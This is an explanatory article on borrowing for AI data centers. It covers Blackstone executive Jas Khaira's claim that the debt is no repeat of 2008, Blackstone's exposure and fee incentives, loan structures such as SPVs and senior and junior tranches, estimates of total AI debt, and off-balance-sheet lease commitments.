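# Blackstone's Jas Khaira on AI Debt and the Comparison with 2008

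## What did Jas Khaira say about AI debt?

AI debt is money that companies borrow to build or equip data centers, which are buildings full of processors used to train and run AI models. The borrowers range from Google and Microsoft to young companies with few other assets, and the lenders include banks, bond investors, insurers and investment funds. By 2026, people in finance were arguing over whether this borrowing could end as the American mortgage boom did in 2008, when losses on home loans brought down banks and set off a worldwide recession. Jas Khaira, who leads the San Francisco hub for AI deals at the investment firm Blackstone, argued at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference that October that borrowing for data centers is far from a threat like that of 2008.

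Disrupt is a yearly conference for startups and their investors. Moscone Center's *TechCrunch Disrupt 2026* gives the dates as October 13 to 15, in San Francisco. CMSWire's *TechCrunch Disrupt San Francisco 2026* lists the venue as Moscone West and the expected audience as founders, venture capitalists and technology leaders. Many people in such an audience depend on continued funding for data centers.

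Khaira is also an insider. He works for Blackstone, the world's largest manager of alternative investments, which are assets outside the ordinary stock and bond markets, such as private companies, real estate and private loans. The Information's *How CoreWeave's Debt Binge Brought a Perilous Moment of Reckoning* describes him as the firm's lead AI investor. It says he joined Steve Schwarzman, the chief executive, and other top executives at Blackstone's Park Avenue headquarters in New York in early 2023 to debate whether to put billions of dollars into a little-known data center developer called CoreWeave. Blackstone did lend to CoreWeave, which became one of its main AI borrowers. By September 2026 Khaira was Global Head, Blackstone N1, according to the speaker list for The Information's *AI Agenda Live SF 2026*. Blackstone has a lot at stake, including a data center portfolio that Stenlund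 (2026), in *Blackstone går all in på AI*, values at $200 billion.

The question was pressing that month because lenders were demanding more interest on some AI debt, as VCCircle's *Blackstone flags new opportunity in highly leveraged AI boom* (2026) reported, and because CoreWeave's shares slumped at about the same time. A week before the conference, the newsletter writer Ed Zitron (2026) pointed readers to the "current climate around AI data center loans" in *Credit Crunch*. Four days after the conference closed, Hindustan Times' *The AI industry's gigantic debts are making investors nervous* (2026) raised the question of who would pay after a crash.

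People had been comparing AI debt with 2008 before Khaira rejected the comparison. In July, *AI boom's hidden $500B debt look eerily similar to the 2008 mortgage crisis* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported fears on Wall Street that data center builders were repeating the debt mistakes behind 2008. The feared outcome was called a "subprime data center crisis", after the subprime mortgages, loans to home buyers with weak credit, at the center of the earlier collapse. Mark Zandi, chief economist at the research firm Moody's Analytics, was more careful in December 2025, when he called borrowing by AI companies a "mounting potential threat", as quoted in *Borrowing by AI companies represents a 'mounting potential threat to the financial system'* (Paoli, 2025). Zandi and Khaira disagree less than it seems, because a threat can be far smaller than 2008 today and still be growing. Much depends on how fast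 the borrowing rises and who ends up holding the debt.

Blackstone had been answering such comparisons since the spring. In April, Alternative Credit Investor's *Blackstone says today's private credit is 'nothing like 2008'* (2026) reported that the firm objected to "exaggerated claims and misleading comparisons" about loans from investment funds. Investors were then worried about fund loans to software companies, which might lose business to AI, and about corporate borrowers in general after several large bankruptcies. Some American funds that lend to companies had restricted withdrawals when nervous small investors asked for their money back. Khaira, by contrast, was talking about loans that pay for AI. The two risks partly offset each other, since an AI boom strong enough to ruin software companies would also bring customers to data centers. Evidence that one kind of loan is sound reveals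 little about the other.

### What the money buys

An AI data center needs land, a building with heavy cooling, a large supply of electricity, and chips with the equipment to connect them. Supplying the electricity may require new substations or on-site generators. The chips are usually the largest expense. They are mostly GPUs, a market Nvidia dominates, though Google has its own design, the TPU.

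Land does not wear out, and a building can last for decades with repairs, but a chip loses value each time a better one comes onto the market. A lender who finances the building therefore takes quite different risks from one who finances the chips inside it, although both loans count as AI debt.

A data center's owner pays for nearly all of it before the first customer pays anything, then earns rent or computing fees over years, so owners borrow to cover the early costs. Builders had less need to borrow early in the boom. Fortune (2025) reported that technology giants such as Google and Meta had largely funded the first wave of construction themselves, but that by August 2025 the money was increasingly coming from bond investors and private lenders. Private equity firms, which buy and run companies with their clients' money, have also invested. According to a letter to Blackstone on the Senate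 Banking Committee's website, their capital has accounted for about 90% of the value of data center deals since 2022. That figure covers only deals, so it excludes what a company like Google builds for itself.

A second reason to borrow is that it raises the owner's profit when things go well. Suppose an owner puts $2 billion into a $10 billion data center and borrows the rest. If the property's value rises 10%, the owner makes $1 billion, a 50% return before interest. A 10% fall would lose half of the owner's money. This magnifying effect is called leverage, and it works the same way for an investment fund or a bank that borrows to hold loans.

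### How the loans work

The safest borrowers are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. When one of them sells an ordinary corporate bond, the whole company owes the money. Fortune judged such debt likely safe because profits from existing businesses can cover the interest even if a data center earns less than expected. Rating agencies rate borrowers that are unlikely to default as investment grade, and debt with a lower rating is called junk.

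Neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI computing and borrow heavily to buy the chips, have no such cushion. Many of their loans are backed by collateral, an asset the lender may take and sell if the borrower stops paying. The collateral is often the GPUs themselves, an arrangement that Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* rates as riskier. The lender's protection then depends on the resale price of used chips, quite possibly at a time when other lenders are selling the same chips.

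Part of the money comes from private credit, which means loans made by investment funds and insurers instead of banks or the public bond market. A private lender negotiates terms directly with the borrower and can move quickly on a large, unusual project. But the loans rarely trade, so fund managers have to estimate what they are worth, and outsiders have no daily price to help them judge whether a borrower is in trouble.

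The company that uses the chips often does not owe the debt that paid for them. Lenders and owners set up a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that owns particular assets and owes the money that paid for them. Chicago Booth gives the example of an SPV that Blackstone and Apollo, another big investment firm, created in June 2026 to raise $35 billion of debt for the computing capacity of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The SPV was to buy chips with the money and use the rent from leasing them to pay the lenders. Anthropic did not receive the money. Such an arrangement gives lenders a claim on specific assets. It can also keep the borrowing out of the debt that the user of the chips reports, which is why critics speak of hidden debt, although the user still has to pay the rent.

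Lenders to the same project do not all take the same risk. Senior lenders are repaid first. Junior lenders are repaid next and earn more interest because they take losses sooner. The owner gets whatever remains. Suppose the $10 billion data center has $6 billion of senior debt, $2 billion of junior debt and $2 billion from its owner, and the tenant leaves, forcing the lenders to sell the whole property.

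| Sale price | Senior lenders (owed $6 billion) | Junior lenders (owed $2 billion) | Owner (put in $2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 billion | $6 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| $7 billion | $6 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | nothing | nothing |

The figures are invented and real contracts have more layers, but the example shows why "the loan went bad" is vague. At a price of $7 billion, the project has failed, the owner has lost everything, the junior lenders have lost half, and the senior lenders have lost nothing.

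Lenders charge for this risk through the credit spread, the extra interest a borrower pays above the rate on a safe government bond. If the government pays 4.5% and the data center pays 7.5%, the spread is three percentage points, or $180 million a year on a $6 billion loan. A wider spread affects a borrower with a fixed-rate loan only when the loan falls due and the borrower has to refinance, taking out a new loan to repay the old one. At a spread of five points, the same $6 billion would cost another $120 million a year, and a borrower with thin profits may be unable to find a lender. EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* reports that the rating agency Moody's has drawn attention to loans that come due between 2027 and 2029.

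Blackstone has cash to lend and also holds earlier loans, so wider spreads affect it in two ways. It can now charge more on new loans, which is why its president, Jon Gray, spoke on October 22 of a possible opportunity in some AI debt. But the loans it made earlier at lower rates would now sell for less.

### Three claims that sound alike

A person who calls the alarm about AI debt exaggerated may mean any of the following:

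- AI debt will not cause a banking crisis.
- Borrowers will repay the loans.
- Blackstone's own loans are safe.

Khaira's remarks at Disrupt support only the claim about a banking crisis. Systemic risk set 2008 apart. This is the risk that losses in one market disable the wider financial system, so that even sound businesses with no connection to the original loans cannot borrow. The argument that data center borrowing is far from that concerns who would bear losses and how far they would spread, and leaves open how large they will be.

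Investors can lose a lot of money without a banking crisis, as they did in the telecom bust. American telecom companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay fiber-optic cable, much of which had no customers when the boom ended. Many of the companies went bankrupt, including WorldCom in 2002, and their bondholders lost a great deal of money, but the country's banks kept working. A prediction in 2000 that telecom debt would not bring down the banking system would have been correct, but it would not have helped anyone who owned the bonds.

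Some of the alarm about AI debt in 2026 concerned problems short of a banking crisis. In a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, Rebecca Patterson cited a Bank of America survey in which almost 40% of fund managers picked hyperscalers' capital spending as the likeliest source of a panic in the debt market. Hyperscalers are the strongest borrowers of all, but bond prices can drop sharply without a single default if too many bonds come to market at once. Her co-host Sebastian Mallaby described a related worry. As the government's own borrowing costs rose, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that AI companies issue medium-term bonds in place of so many long-term ones. Khaira's comparison with 2008 does not address that concern, which would remain even if every AI company paid its debts in full.

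Khaira's argument about 2008 could be right even if a borrower such as CoreWeave failed. Whether borrowers will repay depends on rent, chip prices and refinancing, and defenders of the loans use other arguments to address that. Blackstone and its rivals Ares and Blue Owl stress the long leases that their tenants have signed, EconoTimes reports, while Moody's points to construction delays. Khaira's colleague Gray told CNBC on October 22 that CoreWeave's business remained sound. He conceded, according to EconoTimes' *Blackstone COO Says CoreWeave's Fundamentals Remain Strong Amid Funding Strain*, that AI cloud companies will find it hard to finance the capacity they have promised.

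Whether Blackstone's own loans are safe is a narrower question still, and depends on which borrowers the firm chose, what collateral it took and how much of its lending is senior. As the table suggests, a senior lender can be repaid in full even in a bust, while a junior lender can lose money in a good year if the borrower's only tenant leaves. If borrowers everywhere repaid in full, Blackstone would get its money back and there would be no defaults to threaten the banks. But a sound banking system or careful lending by Blackstone would not mean that other lenders get repaid.

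Khaira's job gives readers reason both to trust his view and to doubt it. He arranges these deals, so he sees leases and loan terms that outside critics do not. But his firm also needs other lenders to stay willing to lend, because borrowers who cannot refinance cannot easily repay Blackstone. And 2008 is an easy standard for a lender to choose, since very few credit busts have been nearly as severe.

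## What does Blackstone stand to gain or lose from AI debt?

Blackstone owns data centers, lends to companies that run them, and arranges for other investors to put money into both. It managed $1.37 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, VCCircle reported. Most of that belongs to clients. About 7% of the total, or roughly $96 billion, is in AI infrastructure, including both loans and ownership stakes. Yet the usual figure for the data center portfolio alone is $200 billion, more than twice as much.

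The two numbers measure different things. According to Stenlund, the $200 billion includes debt and projects still under construction, while the 7% appears to count mainly the money of Blackstone's investors. The $10 billion data center described earlier had $8 billion of debt and $2 billion from its owner. If Blackstone's funds owned it, it would add $10 billion to the portfolio and perhaps only $2 billion to the investors' money. The gap can't be used to work out how indebted the data centers are, because the 7% also covers loans to outside companies, which aren't part of the portfolio.

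The $200 billion figure is also a little uncertain. Stenlund dates it to July, but on a July 23 investor call the chief executive, Steve Schwarzman, gave $185 billion, which also includes unfinished facilities (Blackstone, 2026). *The Hater's Guide To Blackstone*, a hostile account by Zitron (2026), gives $275 billion for a broader category that includes other digital infrastructure. The growth is clearer than the exact level. Stenlund gives $55 billion for June 2024, and Schwarzman gave $130 billion for the start of 2026. He told investors that the platform could double again over the next few years.

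### Owner and lender

| Date | Holding or deal | Size | Blackstone's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | QTS, data centers in the United States and Europe | $10 billion | Owner |
| 2024 | AirTrunk, data centers in Asia and Australia | More than A$24 billion (about US$16 billion) | Owner, with a Canadian pension fund |
| February 2026 | Firmus, an Australian AI infrastructure company | $10 billion debt facility | Lead lender |
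| May 2026 | New AI cloud company with Google | $5 billion of equity, about $25 billion with borrowing | Majority owner |
| November 2026 | 13 buildings on two Amazon campuses | $5 billion | Manager of the trust that agreed to buy them |

In the second quarter of 2026, QTS added more to the value of Blackstone's investments than any other holding. Blackstone bought QTS a year before ChatGPT came out, and Stenlund writes that demand then used up QTS's reserve of building land in 18 months. Blackstone also sold its stake in a group of data centers that were fully leased but still under construction, at what Schwarzman called a multibillion-dollar gain. But two companies with ties to Blackstone have recently postponed stock market listings in Asia, according to Stenlund.

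Blackstone is a lender in the Firmus deal. Firmus (2026) announced that funds managed by Blackstone had led the financing, with support from the investment firm Coatue, for a chain of Australian data centers that may reach 1.6 gigawatts by 2028. Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised Firmus, describes the loan as senior and secured, and says it will pay for AI computing equipment, first at a site in Melbourne. The $10 billion is the size of the whole loan, so Blackstone's share may be smaller.

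Blackstone's funds have committed $5 billion of equity to the Google venture, a new company that expects to have its first 500 megawatts of capacity running in 2027, according to Blackstone's release (2026). Google supplies the TPUs, software and services. Campbell's *Inside Blackstone’s Bid to Rule Over AI Financing* instead described the deal as a promise to spend $5 billion on 500 megawatts' worth of TPUs. The Next Web's *Blackstone takes the majority position in Google’s new TPU cloud* puts the total at roughly $25 billion including borrowing. If everything beyond Blackstone's $5 billion were debt, a 20% fall in the value of the assets would wipe out the owners' equity.

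Khaira's group at Blackstone, N1, backs the venture, and the release quotes him calling Google's chips "exactly the kind of platform BXN1 was built to back." So he was speaking partly as a borrower when he told the audience at Disrupt that data center borrowing was not a repeat of 2008. The new company will need lenders, and if they get nervous, it will pay more to borrow or build less.

Blackstone has kept buying since the October slump. The Irish Times' *Blackstone Reit to buy Amazon data centres in $5bn deal* (2026) reported the first investment by Blackstone's new data center trust on November 16. The trust is a REIT, a company that owns property and passes most of the rent to its shareholders. It raised $2 billion on the stock market earlier in the year, before investors knew what it would buy. The Amazon buildings are "powered shells", which come with an electricity supply but without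 the chips, so the trust avoids the risk of owning aging processors.

Blackstone has also become a major lender to CoreWeave and took part in the $35 billion chip financing for Anthropic. It holds shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, and has invested in power plants, pipelines and utilities. A slump in demand for AI would hurt most of these investments at once, because an AI developer short of cash is a bad tenant and a bad investment, and buys less electricity.

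### How Blackstone gets paid

Unlike a bank, Blackstone earns its money mainly from fees on the funds it manages and relatively little from loan interest. When Firmus pays interest, the money goes to the funds that made the loan and, after fees, to the clients invested in those funds.

The steadiest income is the management fee, a yearly charge on the money Blackstone manages. Morningstar's *Blackstone Inc* reports $961.6 billion of fee-earning assets at the end of June 2026. Credit and insurance made up 33% of those assets but 25% of base management fees, while private equity made up 28% of the assets and 35% of the fees. By that reckoning, Blackstone earns about 40% less in base fees on a dollar in lending than on a dollar in private equity, so it has more to gain from owning AI companies and buildings than from lending to them.

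Performance fees give Blackstone a share of the profits. In a simplified hypothetical case, clients put $1 billion into a fund that charges 1% a year and a fifth of any gain. If the assets rise by $200 million, the manager collects $50 million. If they fall by $200 million, it still collects $10 million, and the clients bear the loss. Because the manager shares in the gains but does not share equally in the losses, risk is more attractive to the manager than to the clients.

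In most private funds, the manager has to wait for a sale to collect performance fees. Some of Blackstone's newer funds for individuals have no end date, and Blackstone can collect these fees at intervals, based on estimated values. One of them is BREIT, a property fund with $57 billion of net assets in June. Data centers made up 27% of its portfolio, and Blackstone's performance revenue from it nearly tripled in a year. Because Blackstone earns fees on the estimated value of data centers, it has a direct interest in other people's confidence about what they are worth, though the estimates may well be right.

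Blackstone earns transaction fees when a deal closes and keeps them even if the borrower later gets into trouble. These fees reached a record $321 million in the second quarter, nearly double the year before. Michael Chae, the chief financial officer, attributed part of the rise to custom loans for highly rated companies.

In response to an analyst's question on the July call, it emerged that Blackstone's credit business had $84 billion that clients had committed but it had not yet invested. Chae said this money "largely earns fees as it’s invested" and called it a "coiled spring" for future fees. Much of it therefore brings in little until Blackstone finds someone to lend it to, and AI companies want to borrow tens of billions of dollars at a time. Although this does not make the loans bad, it gives Blackstone a reason to make them regardless of their quality.

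Blackstone reports on its clients in separate groups. Institutions, such as pension funds, are the traditional core. In June, insurers had $290 billion with the firm, and individuals, mostly wealthy ones, had $324 billion. The individuals' total reached a record $330 billion by the end of September, according to *Blackstone Q3 earnings* (Almazora, 2026). Gray told analysts that insurers want private loans because they pay more than public bonds with the same rating, and because an insurer can leave part of its money tied up for years. If a loan in an insurer's account fails, the insurer, not Blackstone, takes the loss and still owes policyholders the pensions and claims it has promised.

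So the firm could survive losses that hurt its clients badly, but it would almost certainly be hurt too. In June it had $7.5 billion of performance revenue that it had earned on paper but not yet collected, and much of that would disappear if values dropped. Nine of its ten largest investment gains in the second quarter were in holdings related to AI. Clients who lose money also tend not to invest in the next fund, which may be the larger danger for a firm that depends on fees.

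### Nervous clients and a falling share price

Some clients were already asking for their money back. The Blackstone Private Credit Fund (BCRED) lends to private companies and sells its shares to individuals. Because these loans take time to sell, the fund normally limits withdrawals to 5% of its shares per quarter. In March 2026 it let investors withdraw a record 7.9%, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone’s Gray Defends Credit Portfolio Marks as Shares Slump* (2026). Gray called the worries "a ton of noise."

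In the second quarter the fund kept to its limit and met about half of the requests, which implies that investors had asked to redeem about 10% of the shares. Net of new sales, $1.2 billion left the fund. Gray said in July that requests were down "materially" early in the third quarter. VCCircle reported that by September Blackstone was describing them as still elevated. Both statements can be true, since requests could fall well below 10% and still be unusually high.

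BCRED mostly lends to ordinary companies, so the withdrawals are poor evidence of how investors view AI debt. But they show how Blackstone can lose fee income without a wave of defaults. Chae linked slower growth in credit management fees to funds like BCRED. The limit on withdrawals helps clients who stay, because the fund doesn't have to sell loans at low prices. It also keeps money in the fund, where Blackstone can charge fees for managing it.

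Blackstone's shares had fallen nearly 30% for the year by the close on October 21, while the broader market had gained 13%. AI debt is again only part of the explanation. Other asset managers had fallen about as much, and VCCircle attributed the decline to expectations of slower growth and fears about how AI would affect the companies these firms own. Blackstone's shares rose 6.2% the next day after it beat forecasts for third-quarter profit. Fee-related earnings grew 6%, but earnings from selling investments fell 34%, to about $332 million, because dealmaking was slow.

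### Can Blackstone pass on higher interest?

On that day's call, an analyst asked Gray about the wider credit spreads on AI debt. Gray replied that on "new assets that you haven't yet leased" an owner could get a higher yield "to absorb this," and might even end up better off. He was speaking as a landlord, whose yield is the rent as a share of what the data center cost. He meant that tenants would pay more rent when borrowing costs more.

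Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and brings in $700 million a year after running costs, a yield of 7%. The owner has borrowed $8 billion at 6% and pays $480 million a year in interest, which leaves $220 million. At 7% interest, the owner would pay $560 million and keep $140 million, over a third less. To get back to $220 million, the owner would need a yield of 7.8%. Any rent above that would be extra profit, which is the opportunity Gray had in mind.

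The remedy works only for a building without a tenant, and it depends on a future tenant agreeing. Gray expects tenants to agree because he sees a worldwide shortage of computing, which he described in July. Where a lease already fixes the rent, a higher interest rate at refinancing reduces the owner's profit. Blackstone has many leased buildings, and QTS was selling debt again in November 2026.

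The overall effect of the wider spreads on Blackstone depends on how much it still has to lend at the new rates, how much its companies have to refinance, and when. Gray's answer covers the part of the business that wider spreads help most.

### Warren's questions

Public pressure on Blackstone over its data centers began before the October slump. On June 10, 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Schwarzman with questions about the firm's data center and energy holdings and asked for answers by June 27.

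Her financial argument concerns leveraged buyouts, in which a private equity firm buys a company mostly with borrowed money that the company must then repay. Warren wrote that most of the 451 private equity deals for data centers from 2022 to 2024 were leveraged buyouts, and that such a buyout makes a company ten times more likely to go bankrupt than similar companies. She warned that if a data center company could not repay its debt, losses might spread to other financial institutions. Khaira dismissed a similar fear in October.

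The tenfold figure calls for caution because Warren took it from groups that campaign against private equity. Her examples of failed buyouts also come from health care and retail. A shop chain has to keep attracting customers, while a data center may have one tenant with a long contract. But if that tenant leaves, the data center loses all its rental income at once.

Warren asked for a list of the payments that any bankrupt data center had made to its private equity owner in the previous two years. An owner can have a company borrow money and pay it out as a dividend, which lets the owner recover its stake before the lenders know whether they will be repaid. If Blackstone did this, it could lose far less on a failed data center than the headline value suggests. Warren asked whether this had happened, but gave no example of it at a Blackstone data center.

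She also raised the cost to households. Utilities build power plants and lines for data centers and often spread the expense over all their customers. If the boom ends and companies abandon some sites, households could go on paying for equipment that nobody needs, even if every lender is repaid. Warren noted that Blackstone had bought a power plant in Virginia, where it also controls as much as 1,000 megawatts of data center demand.

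### How much should the interest count?

Blackstone would want people to stay calm about AI debt whether or not the debt was sound, so Khaira's calm is only weak evidence that it is sound. Blackstone's interest is no evidence that he is wrong, either, because his argument about 2008 rests on facts about who has lent what to whom, which don't depend on who states them.

Blackstone's continued commitment of billions is weak evidence that the debt is safe, because the money is its clients' and its fees start when that money is invested. A manager in that position can sensibly make investments that a person risking personal savings would refuse. Blackstone does have reason to be careful, since it still has performance fees to collect and new funds to raise. Schwarzman told investors in July that the firm was "mindful of the potential for excessive exuberance" and had chosen its deals carefully.

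Khaira can see the leases and loan terms, which counts in his favor. Gray plausibly argues that owning so many companies also makes Blackstone a better judge of borrowers.

But this knowledge helps most in judging whether Blackstone's own loans are safe. It helps somewhat in judging whether AI borrowers in general will repay, since Blackstone sees a lot of the market, though it presumably turns down the worst deals and other lenders may have accepted them. It helps least in judging Khaira's claim about whether AI debt could bring down banks. That depends on how much the banks have lent to data centers and to the funds that lend to data centers, and on how much those funds and the insurers have borrowed. Blackstone's loan files contain only a small part of this information.

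## How much has been borrowed to build AI data centers, and by whom?

AI debt totaled more than $1 trillion in the second half of 2026, and the hyperscalers owed about half of it. Nobody has an exact total, because many of the loans are private and a company like Amazon doesn't set particular bonds aside for AI. Stefan Hepp, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, sorted the debt by type in the school's August piece, *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* The rows below run roughly from the safest borrowers to the riskiest.

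| Type of debt | What repays it | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler bonds | Profits of the whole company | $520 billion | Observed |
| Project and data center loans | Rent from a particular site | $250 billion | Observed, rounded |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | A pool of rents or loans | $60 billion | Observed, rounded |
| Private credit | Varies by deal | $200 billion | Hepp's estimate |
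| Loans secured on GPUs and other assets | Fees for computing, or sale of the chips | $35 billion | Observed, rounded |
| Total | | $1,065 billion | |

The project loans fall due much sooner than the hyperscalers' bonds, so the project borrowers have to refinance earlier. The borrowers in the last row are neoclouds.

Hepp contrasts his private credit figure with "an observed total", which implies that the others come from known deals. The private credit estimate could be well off, because private lenders don't have to publish each loan and much of the debt sits in SPVs. Axios' *How growing credit risk could pop the AI bubble* (2025) pointed out that outsiders then struggle to tell whether the technology company, the lender or a fund's investors bear the risk.

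The rows may also overlap, which would make the total too high. Most of them group loans by what repays them, but the private credit row groups them by lender. If a Blackstone fund makes a loan to a neocloud secured by its GPUs, the loan fits both of the last two rows.

Chipmakers' support for their own customers has the opposite effect. Hepp left it out because nobody can measure it reliably. An example of this support is the $6.3 billion deal Nvidia made in September 2025 to buy whatever data center capacity CoreWeave fails to sell through early 2032. The deal makes lenders more willing to lend to CoreWeave, although it isn't a loan itself.

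### How fast the debt is growing

By Hepp's count, the hyperscalers sold about $28 billion of bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, when they still paid for most of their investment themselves. They sold about $120 billion in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026.

Bond sales had reached roughly $229 billion by the end of November, based on the company totals in Brill (2026), *Who pays for the AI revolution?* Amazon had sold about $99 billion, Alphabet $80 billion, Meta and Oracle $25 billion each, and Microsoft none. Rijo's *AI's debt bill* (2026) reports that Meta sold bonds that run to 2065 and Alphabet sold a 100-year note. The chips will be scrap long before these bonds mature, so the buyers are trusting Meta and Alphabet to survive as companies, whatever happens to the data centers.

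The sales figures also show that the first row of Hepp's table includes some debt unrelated to AI, so a strict count of AI debt would be smaller. Hyperscalers sold about $490 billion of bonds from 2020 to November 2026, less than the $520 billion he found. Some of his total must therefore be older than 2020, and companies sold more of it between then and the start of the AI boom, to pay for things like warehouses and takeovers.

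Other counts of borrowing in 2026 are much higher than Brill's because they include more borrowers and more kinds of debt. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported a forecast that the Bank of England published in November. 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026), a Chinese market report, counted data center developers as well as cloud companies. The Federal Reserve's count was the broadest, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (2026).

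| Count | Borrowing in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Brill | about $229 billion | Bonds of four hyperscalers, to late November |
| Bank of England, in Morningstar | more than $305 billion | Hyperscaler bonds, forecast for the full year |
| 金融界 | nearly $368 billion | Bonds of cloud companies and data center developers, to late October |
| Federal Reserve, in Lichtenberg | more than $680 billion | Debt tied to advanced computing, to October |

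The Bank of England counts SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, as a sixth hyperscaler, according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026). Even the Fed's figure is incomplete because it leaves out private securities that a borrower places directly with a few investors, though it includes those that large institutions can resell to one another, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

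Borrowing has accelerated sharply by every count. The Fed's figure for roughly the first ten months of 2026 is about five times its figure for all of 2023. Advanced computing also made up about 31% of new investment-grade debt from American nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023.

The Fed estimates that borrowers owed more than $1.1 trillion of public debt for advanced computing in October. Hepp's total is similar but includes private credit, which the Fed's excludes. Adding his $200 billion of private credit to the Fed's figure gives about $1.3 trillion, a reasonable rough total for late 2026. Much of this debt is less than a year old, so few of the borrowers have had to refinance.

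### Spending more than they earn

The hyperscalers are borrowing because their capital spending, the money spent on buildings and equipment, is catching up with the cash their businesses produce. They spent about $380 billion in 2025. Hepp reported in August that they were on course to spend roughly double that in 2026, or about $760 billion, which would exceed their operating cash flow.

By the autumn, several of these companies were spending more on capital projects than their businesses produced in cash. Amazon's business produced $42.4 billion of cash in the quarter that ended in September, while the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment (Moltzen, 2026, *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*). Alphabet's cash fell $9.1 billion short of its capital spending, and Oracle's latest figures show $28.5 billion of capital spending against $23.1 billion of cash.

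More borrowing followed between October 29 and November 5, when four companies raised $50 billion and 15 billion euros for data centers, Moltzen writes. ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026), a Russian report, counted more than $131 billion in planned loans and share sales by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The total includes an $80 billion credit line for Amazon, which becomes debt only if Amazon draws on it.

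Brill argues that the hyperscalers can afford this borrowing. Their debt rose by $365 billion after the end of 2024, but their EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) rose by $323 billion. If the EBITDA increase is a yearly figure, the extra earnings would cover the extra debt in about 14 months.

The comparison makes the companies' finances look better than they are, though, because EBITDA leaves out depreciation, the cost of equipment wearing out, and AI companies have to keep replacing their chips. In Brill's own forecast, free cash flow, which is what remains after capital spending, falls to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turns positive only by 2029. The companies would have to cover the gap with savings, new shares or more debt.

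Brill manages bonds for the investment firm Invesco, which may hold these companies' debt. He also wrote that the firm is keeping cash ready in case their bonds get cheaper, so it isn't clear whether he would benefit more from higher or lower bond prices.

### Promises that don't count as debt

These totals exclude the rent that hyperscalers have promised to pay for data centers that aren't ready yet. Hepp reported that S&P Global Ratings, a credit rating agency, found about $675 billion of such leases. By November the Fed had counted more than $1 trillion at seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and the chipmakers Broadcom and Nvidia.

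A lease of this kind works much like a loan. Suppose a hyperscaler needs the $10 billion data center from the earlier examples. It could borrow the money and build the data center itself, or it could sign a 15-year lease at $1 billion a year and let a developer borrow and build instead. Either way, the hyperscaler has to make large fixed payments for years, even if it doesn't end up needing the computing.

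A loan and a lease look very different in the company's accounts. A loan counts as debt as soon as the company gets the money. Under American accounting rules, a lease goes on the balance sheet only once the building is available to use, and until then the company discloses it in the notes. This makes some sense, since the tenant has received nothing before the building exists. When the lease starts, the company records a liability for the future rent, usually on a separate line from its debt.

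The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, published an article calling such arrangements "shadow borrowing". BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes a typical case in which the hyperscaler owns a minority stake in the SPV, which borrows from private credit funds and other investors. The hyperscaler rents the data center and may also guarantee some of its value.

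Hepp's working paper, *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), calls long commitments "quasi-credit" and warns that they can create a feedback loop. A signed contract makes a developer more valuable, so the developer can borrow more, build more and look for more contracts. If investors doubt the contracts, the developer's value falls and it can borrow less, just when it may need to refinance.

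The Fed found another $2 trillion or more in commitments at the same seven companies. Some are take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a company to pay for something like electricity or computing whether or not it uses it. Others are residual value guarantees, which oblige a company to pay the difference if a building or chip is later worth less than an agreed amount. These guarantees may cost nothing in good times, but in a slump the companies would have to pay on many of them at once.

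The companies' debt is much smaller. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts it at about $800 billion in mid-2026, while Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said in November that he expected it to pass that amount by the end of the year.

It would be a mistake to add the $3 trillion of promises to the debt and call the result "AI debt", for three reasons:

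- **The payments are spread over many years.** The Fed adds them up at face value. The 15 payments in the example come to $15 billion, but at an interest rate of 5% they are worth only about $10.4 billion today.
- **The guarantees are at their maximum.** A company would pay the full amount only if the guaranteed assets became worthless.
- **Some of the money would count twice.** If the developer borrowed $8 billion to build the data center, adding the tenant's $15 billion of rent would give $23 billion for a $10 billion building, even though the rent is what repays the loan.

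The same caution applies to the Bank of England's figure of just over $4 trillion. It combines debt with leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The figure isn't a forecast of losses, but counting only the hyperscalers' $520 billion of bonds would badly underestimate what they have to pay if demand for AI disappoints.

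### Is this like Enron?

In July 2026, International Business Times' *Analysts Hear Echoes Of Enron In AI Data Center Financing* reported that critics saw a resemblance between AI data center financing and Enron, an American energy company that hid debts and losses in SPVs before it collapsed in 2001. The article put the big technology companies' commitments at $1.8 trillion, more than the $1.4 trillion of liabilities on their balance sheets.

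Its main example was Hyperion, a huge data center that Meta is building in Louisiana. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up an SPV that borrowed $27 billion. Meta is the only tenant and makes decisions about construction, but the debt isn't on its books. The critics say Meta's reported debt is misleading because Meta controls the building and will pay for it.

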